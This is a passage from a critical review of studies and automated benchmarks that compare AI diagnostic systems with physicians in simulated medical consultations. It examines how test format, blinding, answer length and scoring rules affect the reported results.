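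In another test, Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from the records of patients with the disease. One model became much less confident in the diagnosis but still ranked it first, so neither top-1 accuracy nor recall at 5 would have changed. Another model switched to a different diagnosis. The same method could be applied to an interview to show which of a model's questions affected its list of diagnoses and which only earned points on a checklist.

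## Studies comparing AI systems with physicians in simulated consultations

A model's score on a simulated consultation is easier to interpret if practising doctors have worked through the same cases. In studies that made this comparison, the AI systems usually scored higher than the doctors, sometimes by a very wide margin. But the doctors often had to type instead of talk, or work without the books and colleagues they would normally consult. Those conditions may explain some of the AI systems' lead, but it is hard to say how much.

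### Google's AMIE study

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care physicians with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model that Google trained to interview patients. AMIE was trained partly on invented consultations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic who knew the diagnosis. Ten physicians worked in Canada and ten in India, and their median experience after residency was seven years.

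The 159 cases came from examination centres in Canada and India and from sample material for a British examination. An actor played each case in two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. Nobody told the actor which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the physician each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, along with plans for tests, treatment and follow-up. Because AMIE and the physicians were given the same cases, differences in case difficulty couldn't favour either side.

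The actors rated each conversation. Three specialists in the relevant field then read both unlabeled transcripts and both unlabeled sets of answers and rated them on 32 scales. They also judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference, and the majority view counted.

AMIE's lists contained the reference diagnosis more often than the physicians' lists at every *k* from one to ten, and all the differences were statistically significant. AMIE always listed ten diagnoses, whereas the physicians listed 5.4 on average, so AMIE had an advantage once *k* exceeded the length of a physician's list. That can't explain why AMIE's first diagnosis also matched the reference more often, since extra entries don't help there.

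The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of the 32 scales. The ratings did not differ significantly on the other two, which were whether the advice about seeing someone in person was appropriate and how often the answers contained invented facts. The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 scales. The exception was admitting mistakes, which often didn't arise.

AMIE's diagnostic lead was significant at every *k* for respiratory and general internal medicine cases, but at no *k* for heart, digestive, or gynaecological and urological cases. Each of those three groups had only 15 to 33 cases, so the study may have missed a real advantage. A bigger limitation is that only ten of the 159 cases were mainly about patients with no new disease to find. AMIE's lead on those ten was not significant, and Tu and colleagues point out that most primary care work is ruling disease out. A system that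 always names ten conditions might look less impressive at that task.

Google funded the study reported in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* and employed all its authors, but 33 specialists and 20 actors gave the marks. The blinding was imperfect. The supplement acknowledges that AMIE's style differed notably from the physicians', so a specialist who had read a few pairs could probably guess which consultation was AMIE's.

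AMIE is also an early system, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how well current systems would do. Google built it on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar results for 149 cases in January 2024. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients who had urgent-care appointments, comparing its management plans with their doctors' plans. Google's researchers now use a much newer model for psychiatric interviews.

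### Better questions, or better use of the answers?

AMIE may have made better diagnoses than the physicians because it asked better questions or because it interpreted the answers better. To test this, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it to list possible diagnoses. These lists weren't significantly worse than the ones from AMIE's own consultations (P = 0.49). They should have been worse if AMIE's questions had been much more useful than the physicians'. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at collecting information and better at interpreting it.

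Other measurements fit that conclusion. The actors said about as many words to AMIE as to the physicians, in about as many turns. The researchers also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of its own and the physicians' consultations, cut off at various points. It did about equally well with both at every length, and the first ten turns were usually enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses.

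The evidence that AMIE was better at interpreting consultations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used an automated grader for this analysis instead of specialists, and Google had built that grader on the same underlying model as AMIE. AMIE's lead over the physicians' own lists was significant only when the grader considered at least the first four diagnoses on each list (the first five if any accepted diagnosis counted as correct). For the first diagnosis alone, P was 0.14. The lead was therefore clearest on longer lists, where AMIE had more entries than many of the physicians. The specialists did find that AMIE led on the first diagnosis, but they didn't mark the diagnoses it made from the physicians' transcripts.

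The evidence that the questioning was equally good also has gaps. AMIE could have picked up diagnostic ideas from the doctor's questions in the transcript as well as from the patient's answers. For example, a question about a swollen calf after a long flight shows that the doctor suspects a blood clot. According to the supplement, the actors may also have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would, which would make the doctor's choice of questions matter less.

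The researchers also did not try the opposite swap, giving AMIE's transcripts to physicians. If the physicians had diagnosed better from AMIE's interviews than from their own, that would have been evidence that AMIE's questions were more useful, at least to a human reader.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on every history-taking scale, but in the transcript swap its histories were not detectably more useful for diagnosis. Similarly, human doctors' checklist scores for history-taking did little to predict their later performance.

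The supplement prints one pair of consultations in full, for a case of chest pain. The patient is a 45-year-old woman whose pain began two hours earlier, and the probable diagnosis is angina or a heart attack. The physician asked whether effort or a deep breath made the pain worse, two of the five discriminating questions at the invented station, and learned that walking did and that rest helped. AMIE asked neither question. It asked what the pain felt like and about her medical history, family and smoking. It learned that she had once had gallstones, which the physician did not learn.

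The physician and AMIE reached similar diagnoses. The physician ranked acute coronary syndrome first, which covers both unstable angina and heart attacks, while AMIE ranked unstable angina and a heart attack as its top two. Their advice differed more. AMIE told the woman to get an in-person assessment immediately, while the physician told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. A marker using the five discriminating questions would have preferred the physician's interview, but AMIE's advice was safer. This is a single case chosen by the developers, but it shows that scoring the questions alone measures little of a consultation's quality.

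### What typing does to a doctor's marks

Doctors rarely take a history by live text chat. In that format they have to type quickly, while a language model can produce a well-organised paragraph in seconds.

Tu and colleagues defend the use of text chat on the grounds that it is the most common way to use a language model and that both AMIE and the physicians were limited to it. The physicians also had two pilot sessions. But the researchers concede that the physicians might have done better with proper training in the medium, that the loss of voice and body language may have been unfair to them, and that the study doesn't represent normal practice, even in telemedicine. Their defence holds for judging who gives the better typed consultation, but not for judging whether AMIE would outperform the same doctors in a surgery or on the phone.

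*Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (2025) reports a smaller study, conducted at Ajou University in September and October 2023. It used the Korean CPX format, with a person acting as an intermediary in every conversation. The doctors were eight senior residents in emergency medicine and four general practitioners. Twelve volunteers played the patients, three for each of four cases: malaria, an asthma attack, cancer pressing on the spinal cord, and acute kidney injury. Each volunteer consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT (running GPT-4) once and a doctor once. One professor of emergency medicine marked all the transcripts. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

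| Measure (out of 5) | Marked by | ChatGPT | Doctors | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | Professor | 3.91 | 2.67 | <0.001 |
| Empathy | Professor | 4.50 | 1.75 | <0.001 |
| Clinical accuracy | Professor | 3.75 | 3.33 | 0.25 |
| Relief of worry | Patients | 4.33 | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| Credibility | Patients | 4.42 | 3.92 | 0.10 |
| Ease of understanding | Patients | 4.67 | 4.50 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT's much higher marks for history-taking, like AMIE's, came without a detectable improvement in the use of the history, which this study measured as the accuracy of diagnosis and treatment. But the study was too small to settle whether ChatGPT was more accurate than the doctors. If the true difference in accuracy were as large as the one observed, a study of this size would detect it only 22% of the time (a power of 0.22). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published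 means and spreads, runs from about 0.2 points in the doctors' favour to 1.1 points in ChatGPT's. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size would require roughly 50 consultations on each side.

The empathy result is the most dramatic and probably the least trustworthy. A moderator relayed every message as text so that the patients wouldn't know whom they were talking to. The moderator also edited the doctors' messages, correcting typing errors, merging short questions and separating questions asked together. In one example, a doctor's chatty "Like for a cold?" became part of a formal question about medication. The moderator left ChatGPT's messages unchanged but delayed them to match a doctor's pace.

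The delay hid ChatGPT's speed from the patients but gave the doctors no extra time to write something kind. The Ajou researchers acknowledge that the editing may have removed pauses and hesitations that convey empathy, and that splitting up a doctor's sentences could make the doctor seem interested only in medical facts. The professor's empathy marks therefore partly reflected the moderator's editing.

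The patients were less critical of the doctors than the professor was. They gave the doctors 3.58 for relieving their worries, whereas the professor gave them an average of 1.75 for empathy, which is below "poor". The questions differ, but the contrast suggests that the conversations seemed better to the patients taking part than to someone reading them. The patients also couldn't tell ChatGPT from the doctors, so a prejudice for or against machines is unlikely to explain their ratings. Relief of worry was the only one of their seven questions with a significant result, and if the questions were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time.

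Only one professor did the marking, which is another weakness, particularly for something as subjective as empathy. The researchers reply that the professor practised on old CPX transcripts and discussed borderline ratings with colleagues. The four cases also came from a textbook published in 2018, which could have been in GPT-4's training data.

*Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* (Huang, Hsieh and Chang, 2024) tested ChatGPT in spoken, face-to-face consultations in Taipei. Five computer science graduates with no medical training asked actors ChatGPT's questions aloud and typed in the replies. Five junior residents interviewed the same actors about the same ten cases. Everyone had ten minutes per case, including the time to write a medical record.

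This time the residents scored much higher than the models on manner. The actors scored each consultation out of 25 for qualities including clear explanation, communication and humane care. The residents' median was 25, compared with 18 for GPT-4 and 15 for the older GPT-3.5. Two senior emergency physicians used audio recordings and the written records to complete the examination's checklist and give a global rating. GPT-4 and the residents had the same median on both measures, with a checklist median of 15.

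The Taipei set-up was unfair to ChatGPT. A computer science student reading its words from a screen won't sound like a doctor, and typing in each answer used up some of the ten minutes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the result might have been different if ChatGPT's words had gone straight to the actors. Because of a usage limit, GPT-4 conducted only 13 of the 50 ChatGPT interviews, too few to show that it equalled the residents on the checklist.

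The two studies used different doctors, cases and markers, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the medium. Still, ChatGPT scored far higher than doctors on empathy when the doctors had to type through a moderator, and far lower on consultation quality when students had to speak for it. Ratings of manner evidently depend heavily on the medium, and a medium that raises one side's scores regardless of ability breaks measurement invariance. A fairer test might have the model speak for itself in a synthetic voice, with doctors talking to the same actors by phone.

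### Longer answers and longer interviews

AMIE wrote significantly more than the physicians and organised its messages more clearly. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have raised its empathy ratings, because long, tidy replies look as though they took time to write, and patients tend to be more satisfied when doctors spend longer with them.

Length can also affect marks for medical content. The Ajou researchers also gave ChatGPT and the doctors a written examination with 32 cases. ChatGPT averaged 5.44 out of 6 for diagnostic accuracy, and the doctors averaged 4.11. On completeness, ChatGPT averaged 2.84 out of 3 and the doctors 1.84. The marking criteria included the number of correct keywords, so an answer that said only "pneumonia" could score lower than a longer one that meant the same thing. Everyone saw the criteria in advance, but writing more still takes more effort for a doctor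 than for a model. None of these studies had markers compare answers of equal length, which would be a fairly easy way to check whether length affected the marks.

The biggest difference in length comes from a study with no human interviewer. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a system for the first interview with a psychiatric patient. The team, mostly from Google, trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated interviews and compared it with the same model before training. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and a separate panel of 15 marked the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them.

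The trained version got a higher overall mark than the untrained version in 46 of 60 matched pairs. It averaged 3.04 out of 5 on a scale of clinical skills, compared with 2.32, and the largest gains were in history-taking. The markers considered its differential diagnosis appropriate in 68% of interviews, twice the untrained version's rate.

The trained version also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with eight for the untrained version. There was no limit on turns, and the psychiatrists playing the patients held back important facts until the interviewer built some rapport and asked the right questions, so a system that kept going would gather more information. Continuing the interview is partly a real skill in psychiatry, since patients may need time before they mention self-harm, but 60 turns may not fit into an ordinary appointment.

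Schmidgall and colleagues reply that, across cases, the gain in marks had no significant correlation with the difference in turns (0.18, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.43). This doesn't rule out an effect of length. The interval includes a moderate correlation, and if most of the benefit comes from the first 20 extra turns, interviews with 40 and 60 extra turns would get similar marks.

The study had no human comparison, a limitation that Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether either version approaches a psychiatrist's standard. This problem is most obvious in the safety results. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the trained version failed to refer a patient urgently enough in 12.9%, compared with 30.5% for the untrained version, but nobody knows how often a psychiatrist would have failed to do so in the same typed conversations. The markers considered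 the trained version's recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in only 47% of interviews with the psychiatrist-actors.

The researchers also replaced the psychiatrist-actors with a simulated patient program while keeping the same automated grader. The trained version's lead grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the increase may be because the trained version had trained with the same program, but it is a reason for caution about leads measured only on simulated patients.

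### Physicians without books or colleagues

Microsoft reported the widest gap between an AI system and physicians. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis, played by language models. The test used 304 of the difficult conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series also used to test o1-preview. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the physician or AI system starts with a short summary and has to request all other findings from a "gatekeeper" language model. Visits and tests have a price, so the benchmark measures cost as well as accuracy.

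In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed 85.5% of the benchmark cases correctly, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. The paper describes this as surpassing physicians fourfold. Microsoft also built the benchmark and ran the comparison itself.

The physicians worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools to ensure a direct comparison of performance, according to Medical Economics (2025). Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that such artificial conditions remove the complexity of real practice.

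The objection seems right for these cases in particular. A doctor faced with such a puzzling illness would normally look things up and ask a specialist. A language model has absorbed much of the medical literature in training and can draw on it throughout the test, so denying physicians their books takes away a resource that the model still has.

Some restriction on what the physicians could consult is arguably reasonable, because the journal publishes the cases with their answers and a physician with a search engine could look up the right one. But a model may also have trained on the same published cases. Microsoft could have avoided both problems by using unpublished cases and letting the physicians consult whatever they liked.

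It is unclear how much of the 65-point gap would remain, though books alone would probably not close it. o1's lead over the physicians on the Boston emergency cases was never more than 20 points. The scoring was different there, but the comparison suggests that much of Microsoft's gap comes from the choice of cases. The physicians' 20% measures how well doctors solve exceptionally hard cases unaided, not how accurate they are with ordinary patients.

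Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the models inside it, since Microsoft's method raised the accuracy of existing models by 11 percentage points on average. The gatekeeper supplies test results as well as history, so the benchmark measures how well a system investigates a case as a whole. A system could do well by ordering the right scan after a poor interview.

### Doctorina and the eight physicians in Warsaw

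The gap was smaller, though still large, on more ordinary cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial system for patients, on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Clinicians from outside the company wrote the cases, choosing conditions roughly in proportion to how often they appear in Polish health-service data. The simulated patient ran on OpenAI's o3, as did Doctorina's doctor component.

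Eight physicians (five specialists and three residents) took part. Four general-purpose models attempted the same cases more than two months later, with only the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." The table shows the percentage of cases in which the main diagnosis matched and the average mark out of 100 for the plans.

| | Matches the reference diagnosis | Matches it or an accepted alternative | Plan for tests | Initial treatment |
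|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina's lead over the physicians falls from 25 percentage points to 12 when accepted alternative diagnoses count as correct. The physicians also move ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten them on the stricter measure. In 28% of cases, a physician's main diagnosis was one the case writers considered a reasonable alternative. Whether those answers are mistakes depends on how clearly each case points to one condition. Ambiguity is less likely to explain why the physicians' main diagnosis was outside the accepted set in 15% of cases, compared with under 3% for Doctorina.

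Both diagnostic measures use only the main diagnosis, so neither is a form of recall at *k* for *k* above 1. The original protocol also included top-3 accuracy, but the reviewers had not recorded it in a usable form. Nkansah and colleagues chose their main analysis afterwards.

Each physician worked through 30 cases in a single session of about six hours, with an average of 12 minutes per case to interview the patient by text and write up the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The physicians had no reference material, though they had practised on one case the day before. Unlike Doctorina, a physician gets tired, and by the 25th case may well write a shorter treatment plan and lose marks for omissions. Some pairs of physicians had the same 30 cases in different orders, so the researchers could check whether marks fell during the session.

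Nkansah and colleagues describe the result as a comparison between a complete product and unaided physicians. They don't claim that the working conditions were normal, and they call for a trial in routine care. They also recognise that eight physicians recruited through professional contacts may not represent physicians in general. Doctorina's lead ranged from 7 points over one physician to 47 over another. The published confidence interval for the 25-point lead, 17.7 to 32.7, allows for variation between cases but treats these eight physicians as fixed, so it is too narrow for a claim about physicians in general.

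The marking is a more serious weakness. Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, and the resident physicians who marked the answers could see whether each came from Doctorina or a doctor. This could bias their judgment of whether a treatment plan was "good" or merely "adequate" more than their judgment of whether two diagnoses matched. The study kept only one final mark per answer, so nobody can calculate how closely the markers agreed.

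The researchers had two eligible runs of Doctorina and based the main results on the one with fewer technical failures. In the other run, Doctorina's lead was nearly the same in diagnosis (23.7 points) but smaller in treatment (17 points instead of 23).

Favouritism towards Doctorina is unlikely to explain the whole of its lead over the physicians, because all four general-purpose models also beat them on the stricter diagnostic measure, and Doctorina's developers had no obvious reason to favour those models. Kimi K3 came within about three points of Doctorina, a gap that could easily be chance. This isn't proof, because different reviewers marked the general-purpose models, and they also knew which model had written each answer.

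The study can't show why the physicians did worse, because Nkansah and colleagues scored only the conclusions drawn from the interviews, not the interviews themselves. The physicians may have asked too little in their 12 minutes, or asked the right questions and drawn the wrong conclusions. The researchers still have records of the dialogues, so they could have Doctorina make diagnoses from the physicians' interviews, as Google did with AMIE. They could also have a new group of physicians make diagnoses from Doctorina's interviews, which Google did not test with AMIE's.

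## Automated benchmarks that score the interview as well as the diagnosis

Unlike the Warsaw study, several benchmarks score the interview questions as well as the conclusions. Most of them replace the patient-actor and the examiner with language models so that they can run hundreds or thousands of cases.

### How an automated station works

The invented chest-pain station could easily be automated. Its writers would start with a case file in which a man of 55 gets chest pain on the stairs, the pain goes within two minutes of stopping, and a heart tracing during exercise is abnormal. A simulated patient program gets the facts the man would know, and a second program often holds the test results. The model under test is given only his age, sex and complaint, so it has to ask for everything else. Once it names a diagnosis, an automated grader compares the transcript and the diagnosis with a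 hidden key, which lists the correct diagnosis and the questions and tests the case calls for.

Designers usually instruct the patient program to answer only the question asked, in everyday language. If it recited the whole history in reply to a greeting, a model that asked almost nothing would do as well as one that asked good questions. Researchers need to test separately whether patient programs and graders follow their instructions.

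The first benchmarks of this kind adopted the examination format but did not measure the interview in much detail. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of clinical skills modelled on the OSCE. CRAFT-MD (Johri and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) compared the diagnoses a model made after talking to a simulated patient with those it made from a written version of the same case.

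In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) also scored what the model asked for. They named their benchmark VivaBench after the viva voce, an oral examination in which the student must request each finding. Their abstract gives 1,152 cases, but the text describes 990 that remained after physicians reviewed them. All the cases come from published case reports. The model interviews and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests, and gives a final diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues report top-*k* accuracy for *k* from 1 to 5. For the interview, they calculate precision (the share of the requested information that was relevant to the diagnosis) and recall (the share of the relevant information that the model requested). Irrelevant questions lower precision, so a model can't get full marks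 by asking about everything.

Most of the six models had higher precision than recall. Their requests were usually relevant but missed a lot, which isn't surprising given how few they made. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six, averaged 4.4 requests per case for history and examination findings, and Qwen 3 averaged 1.8. All six are now well behind the best models available.

No published benchmark seems to combine CPX stations, schema-based scoring and recall at *k*. VivaBench reports recall at *k* and uses something like schema-based scoring. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents EPAG, a benchmark from a Korean team that also comes close. In EPAG, a model interviews a patient before the doctor does. Clinicians listed the findings that matter for each of 26 diseases, and a finding earns two points if it is highly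 significant and one if it is moderately significant, much like the weighted chest-pain checklist. EPAG also reports top-1 and top-*k* accuracy.

But its points come only from the guideline for the disease the patient has. At the chest-pain station, a model could therefore score well by asking only about angina. Schema-based scoring would also give marks for questions about the esophagus and lungs.

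### One missed item fails the case

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model completes an entire encounter without omitting anything important. Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 cases, each with topics the model must ask about and tools it must use. A tool is a command, for example to look up the patient's blood pressure, order a scan or refer the patient to a specialist. The median case has four required topics and five required tools. The model has 32 steps, counting both questions and commands, and can use at most ten of them to talk to the patient.

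For each case, the strict score is

*S* = *D* × *W* × *A* × [*H* = 1]

*D* is 1 if the diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative, *W* is 1 if the model used every required tool, and *A* is 1 if its commands met any conditions on their details. *H* is the share of must-ask topics that the model raised, and the bracket is 1 only if it raised them all. If any factor is 0, the product is 0. The strict pass rate is the average of *S* over all cases.

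Fang and colleagues ran 31 models once on each case. The table shows seven of them, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Must-ask topics raised | Cases with all required tools used | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 84.4 | 49.8 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 88.0 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 53.2 | 23.4 |
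| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8 | 76.5 | 53.8 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4 | 87.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4 | 78.3 | 8.7 | 3.6 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best strict pass rate, at 29.4%, although it got 90.7% of diagnoses right. Much of the gap arises because a strict pass requires success on every component of a case. If a model raises each of four topics 89.9% of the time, independently, it raises all four in 65% of cases (0.899⁴). Multiplying that by the rates for diagnosis and tools gives 0.907 × 0.441 × 0.65, or 26%, which is close to the observed pass rate.

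The figure for tools falls in the same way. A model that uses each of five required tools 85% of the time uses all five in 44% of cases. So Claude Opus 5 may well have done 85–90% of what the clinicians listed. Whether 29% or 85% describes its performance better depends on how much harm one omission does.

The tool requirement is the main reason for low strict pass rates, and part of its effect has little to do with medicine. When Fang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 steps to 45 on a sample of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's strict pass rate rose from 22% to 50%. It used all the required tools in 80% of cases instead of 46%, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. Apparently, the model could choose the right tools but had been running out of steps. The four other models tested gained much less, and chance could explain their gains.

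Single runs on 50 cases are also very noisy. Grok 4.7 fell back to 38% with 60 steps and to 30% with no limit, a drop that a looser step limit would not explain. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 20% of a 50-case sample in one experiment and 8% in another, apparently under the same settings. The main results, from 333 cases, are less noisy, but the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 still runs from about 25% to 34%.

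### Mistakes and alternative routes

A model can also fail a case without doing anything wrong. KlinikeBench's grader gives credit for a must-ask topic only if the model explicitly asks about it, not if the patient volunteers the information. If the man at the chest-pain station mentions unprompted that climbing stairs brings on his pain, a sensible doctor would move on. A model that did the same would fail the case if exertion was a must-ask topic.

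The check on tools is just as literal. It searches the record for the name of each required command, regardless of whether the result was useful. Often the commands return no real result. An order for a laboratory test may produce only an acknowledgement, and missing vital signs come back as fixed default values. If a case requires the command that looks up the patient's history, a model that learns the same facts by asking the patient will fail.

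The clinicians accepted alternative diagnoses, but the strict score allows no alternative to a required question or tool. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues is better in this respect because it lets case writers name acceptable substitutes for an essential question. It would also help to know how often clinicians agree about what is essential. In the American examination that Boulet and colleagues studied, all five physicians agreed that 78% of checklist items were appropriate. If the same share held here, a case with nine requirements would have about a one in ten chance (0.78⁹) of containing no disputed item.

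That is only a rough guide, because the KlinikeBench clinicians were choosing a few essentials, which doctors may agree on more readily. Other clinicians could work through the cases under the same rules as a check, but Fang and colleagues give no pass rate for clinicians. The models' 29% would be a very poor result if experienced doctors passed 90% of the cases, but if the doctors passed 35%, it would mostly reflect how strict the rules are.

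A pass doesn't guarantee a good interview either. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the benchmark. In one case of a dangerous heart rhythm, both it and GPT-6 Astra met every requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked focused questions and explained why the patient needed to go into hospital. Qwen3-4B covered the same topics but then produced garbled sentences and, when it ran out of steps, recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence.

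### Scoring the share of items

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedSP1000, a benchmark that gives partial credit. It has the most direct connection to human examinations, because its 1,638 cases come from peer-reviewed teaching materials that American medical schools use with standardised patients. Liang and colleagues used language models to split each set of materials into an opening scene, a patient script, instructions for a program that controls test results and changes in the patient's condition, and a marking scheme. Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases and rated their quality at 4.78 out of 5 on average.

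The marking schemes contain 24,602 items, about 15 per case. GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, completed 60.4% of the items in an average case. The better of two specialised medical models completed 40.0%. Keeping the best of several attempts by GPT-5.5, or having several copies of it confer, barely improved its score. On the cases used for that comparison, the score rose from 67.1% to 67.8% and 68.0% respectively.

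GPT-5.5's 60.4% on MedSP1000 can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 29.4% on KlinikeBench because the benchmarks have different scoring rules. A model that completed 60% of the items on KlinikeBench would pass hardly any cases. MedSP1000 has the same weakness as an ordinary checklist, because a model can make up for a missed emergency by completing routine items.

The 60.4% also covers more than history-taking, because the cases include breaking bad news, admitting a medical error and treating a stroke, where the items cover drugs and doses. All seven models did worst, at under 30%, on items about learning from practice, such as recognising their own errors. Students usually do this in a discussion with a teacher after the encounter, so the low scores may partly reflect a format that gives models little chance to do so.

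Liang and colleagues conclude that current models aren't reliable enough for clinical practice. The scores show that the models left out much of what the case authors wanted. But the materials are for teaching, and their authors may have listed everything a good student could do rather than only what a safe doctor must do. As with KlinikeBench, scores from practising doctors on the same cases would help to show which.

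### When more history improves the diagnosis

A benchmark that scores both the interview and the diagnosis can show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. On KlinikeBench, thorough interviewing sometimes came with poor diagnosis. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised more of the must-ask topics than Claude Opus 5.5 but got only 29.4% of the diagnoses right.

Seo and colleagues tested the link between interview and diagnosis by varying the length of the interview. The model being tested asks the patient program multiple-choice questions, and another model splits the replies into separate findings. GPT-4o-mini then makes the diagnosis for every interview, so differences in accuracy should come from the interviews. When each interview had five questions, the first diagnosis was correct in 74.6% of cases for GPT-4.1's interviews and 68.2% for human clinicians' interviews.

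When Seo and colleagues let the models ask more questions, up to nine, the models collected more of the findings in the guidelines, but diagnostic accuracy didn't improve. They suggest that a model can fixate on a keyword and ask a string of questions that match the guideline but don't help settle the diagnosis.

The first half of the result was almost inevitable, because the guideline score never deducts points, so further questions can only raise it. It also rewards long lists of options, since each symptom that the patient doesn't select counts as a separate negative finding. The second half is more interesting, but it might be specific to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model that may not have been able to use the extra findings.

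*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) broke 1,000 cases into single facts and measured the share each model uncovered. Across the paper's five sets of cases, GPT-5 found an average of 44% of the facts and got 57% of the diagnoses right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, found 50% of the facts but got only 22% of the diagnoses right.

Long and colleagues then split the work between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini, using one to ask the questions and the other to make the diagnosis and point out gaps in the evidence.

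| Asks the questions | Makes the diagnosis | Facts found | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |

When GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by about seven points when coverage did. The same increase in coverage barely improved accuracy when Qwen2.5-7B made the diagnosis. A fuller history seems to help only a diagnostician who can use it. Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model, was also the better interviewer when it had GPT-5-mini's feedback on what was missing, which would be hard to guess from either model's diagnostic score.

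These coverage figures count every fact in the case record as worth finding. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which are necessary. Coverage alone therefore can't show whether GPT-5's 44% reflects carelessness or the efficient questioning that lowered the family physicians' checklist marks in the 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues.

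The choice and timing of a model's questions also matter. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) tested many variations of an interviewing system built on GPT-4o, using 4,421 cases. In one, they showed the questioner its current list of candidate diagnoses and told it to ask questions that would distinguish between them, as medical teachers recommend. Accuracy was 52.8% when this began at the tenth question and 34.7% when it began at the second, compared with 47.1% for the basic system. The early list was presumably so poor that the model spent the interview choosing between wrong diagnoses.

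Another variation added a component that looked for gaps in the evidence. As intended, the patient program replied "I don't know" much less often, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. Sanghvi and colleagues think the component kept looking for support for the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the system collected more detail about the wrong disease. A coverage score would have improved. The same component was useful in the full system, which added a panel of simulated specialists and other components. Removing it from that system lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%.

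### What a model loses by having to ask

A model that questions patients poorly should diagnose more accurately when it is given the facts than when it has to ask for them. Four teams compared the two conditions. *Hx2Dx* used the largest set of difficult cases, 1,000 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and gave each model up to 50 turns to question the program playing the patient and order tests.

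| Benchmark and model | Given the facts | After its own interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% |
| *Hx2Dx*: GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% |
| *Hx2Dx*: GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% |
| Sanghvi and colleagues: GPT-4o, full system | 66.8% | 57.4% |
| Fang and colleagues: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| Fang and colleagues: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 29.4% |

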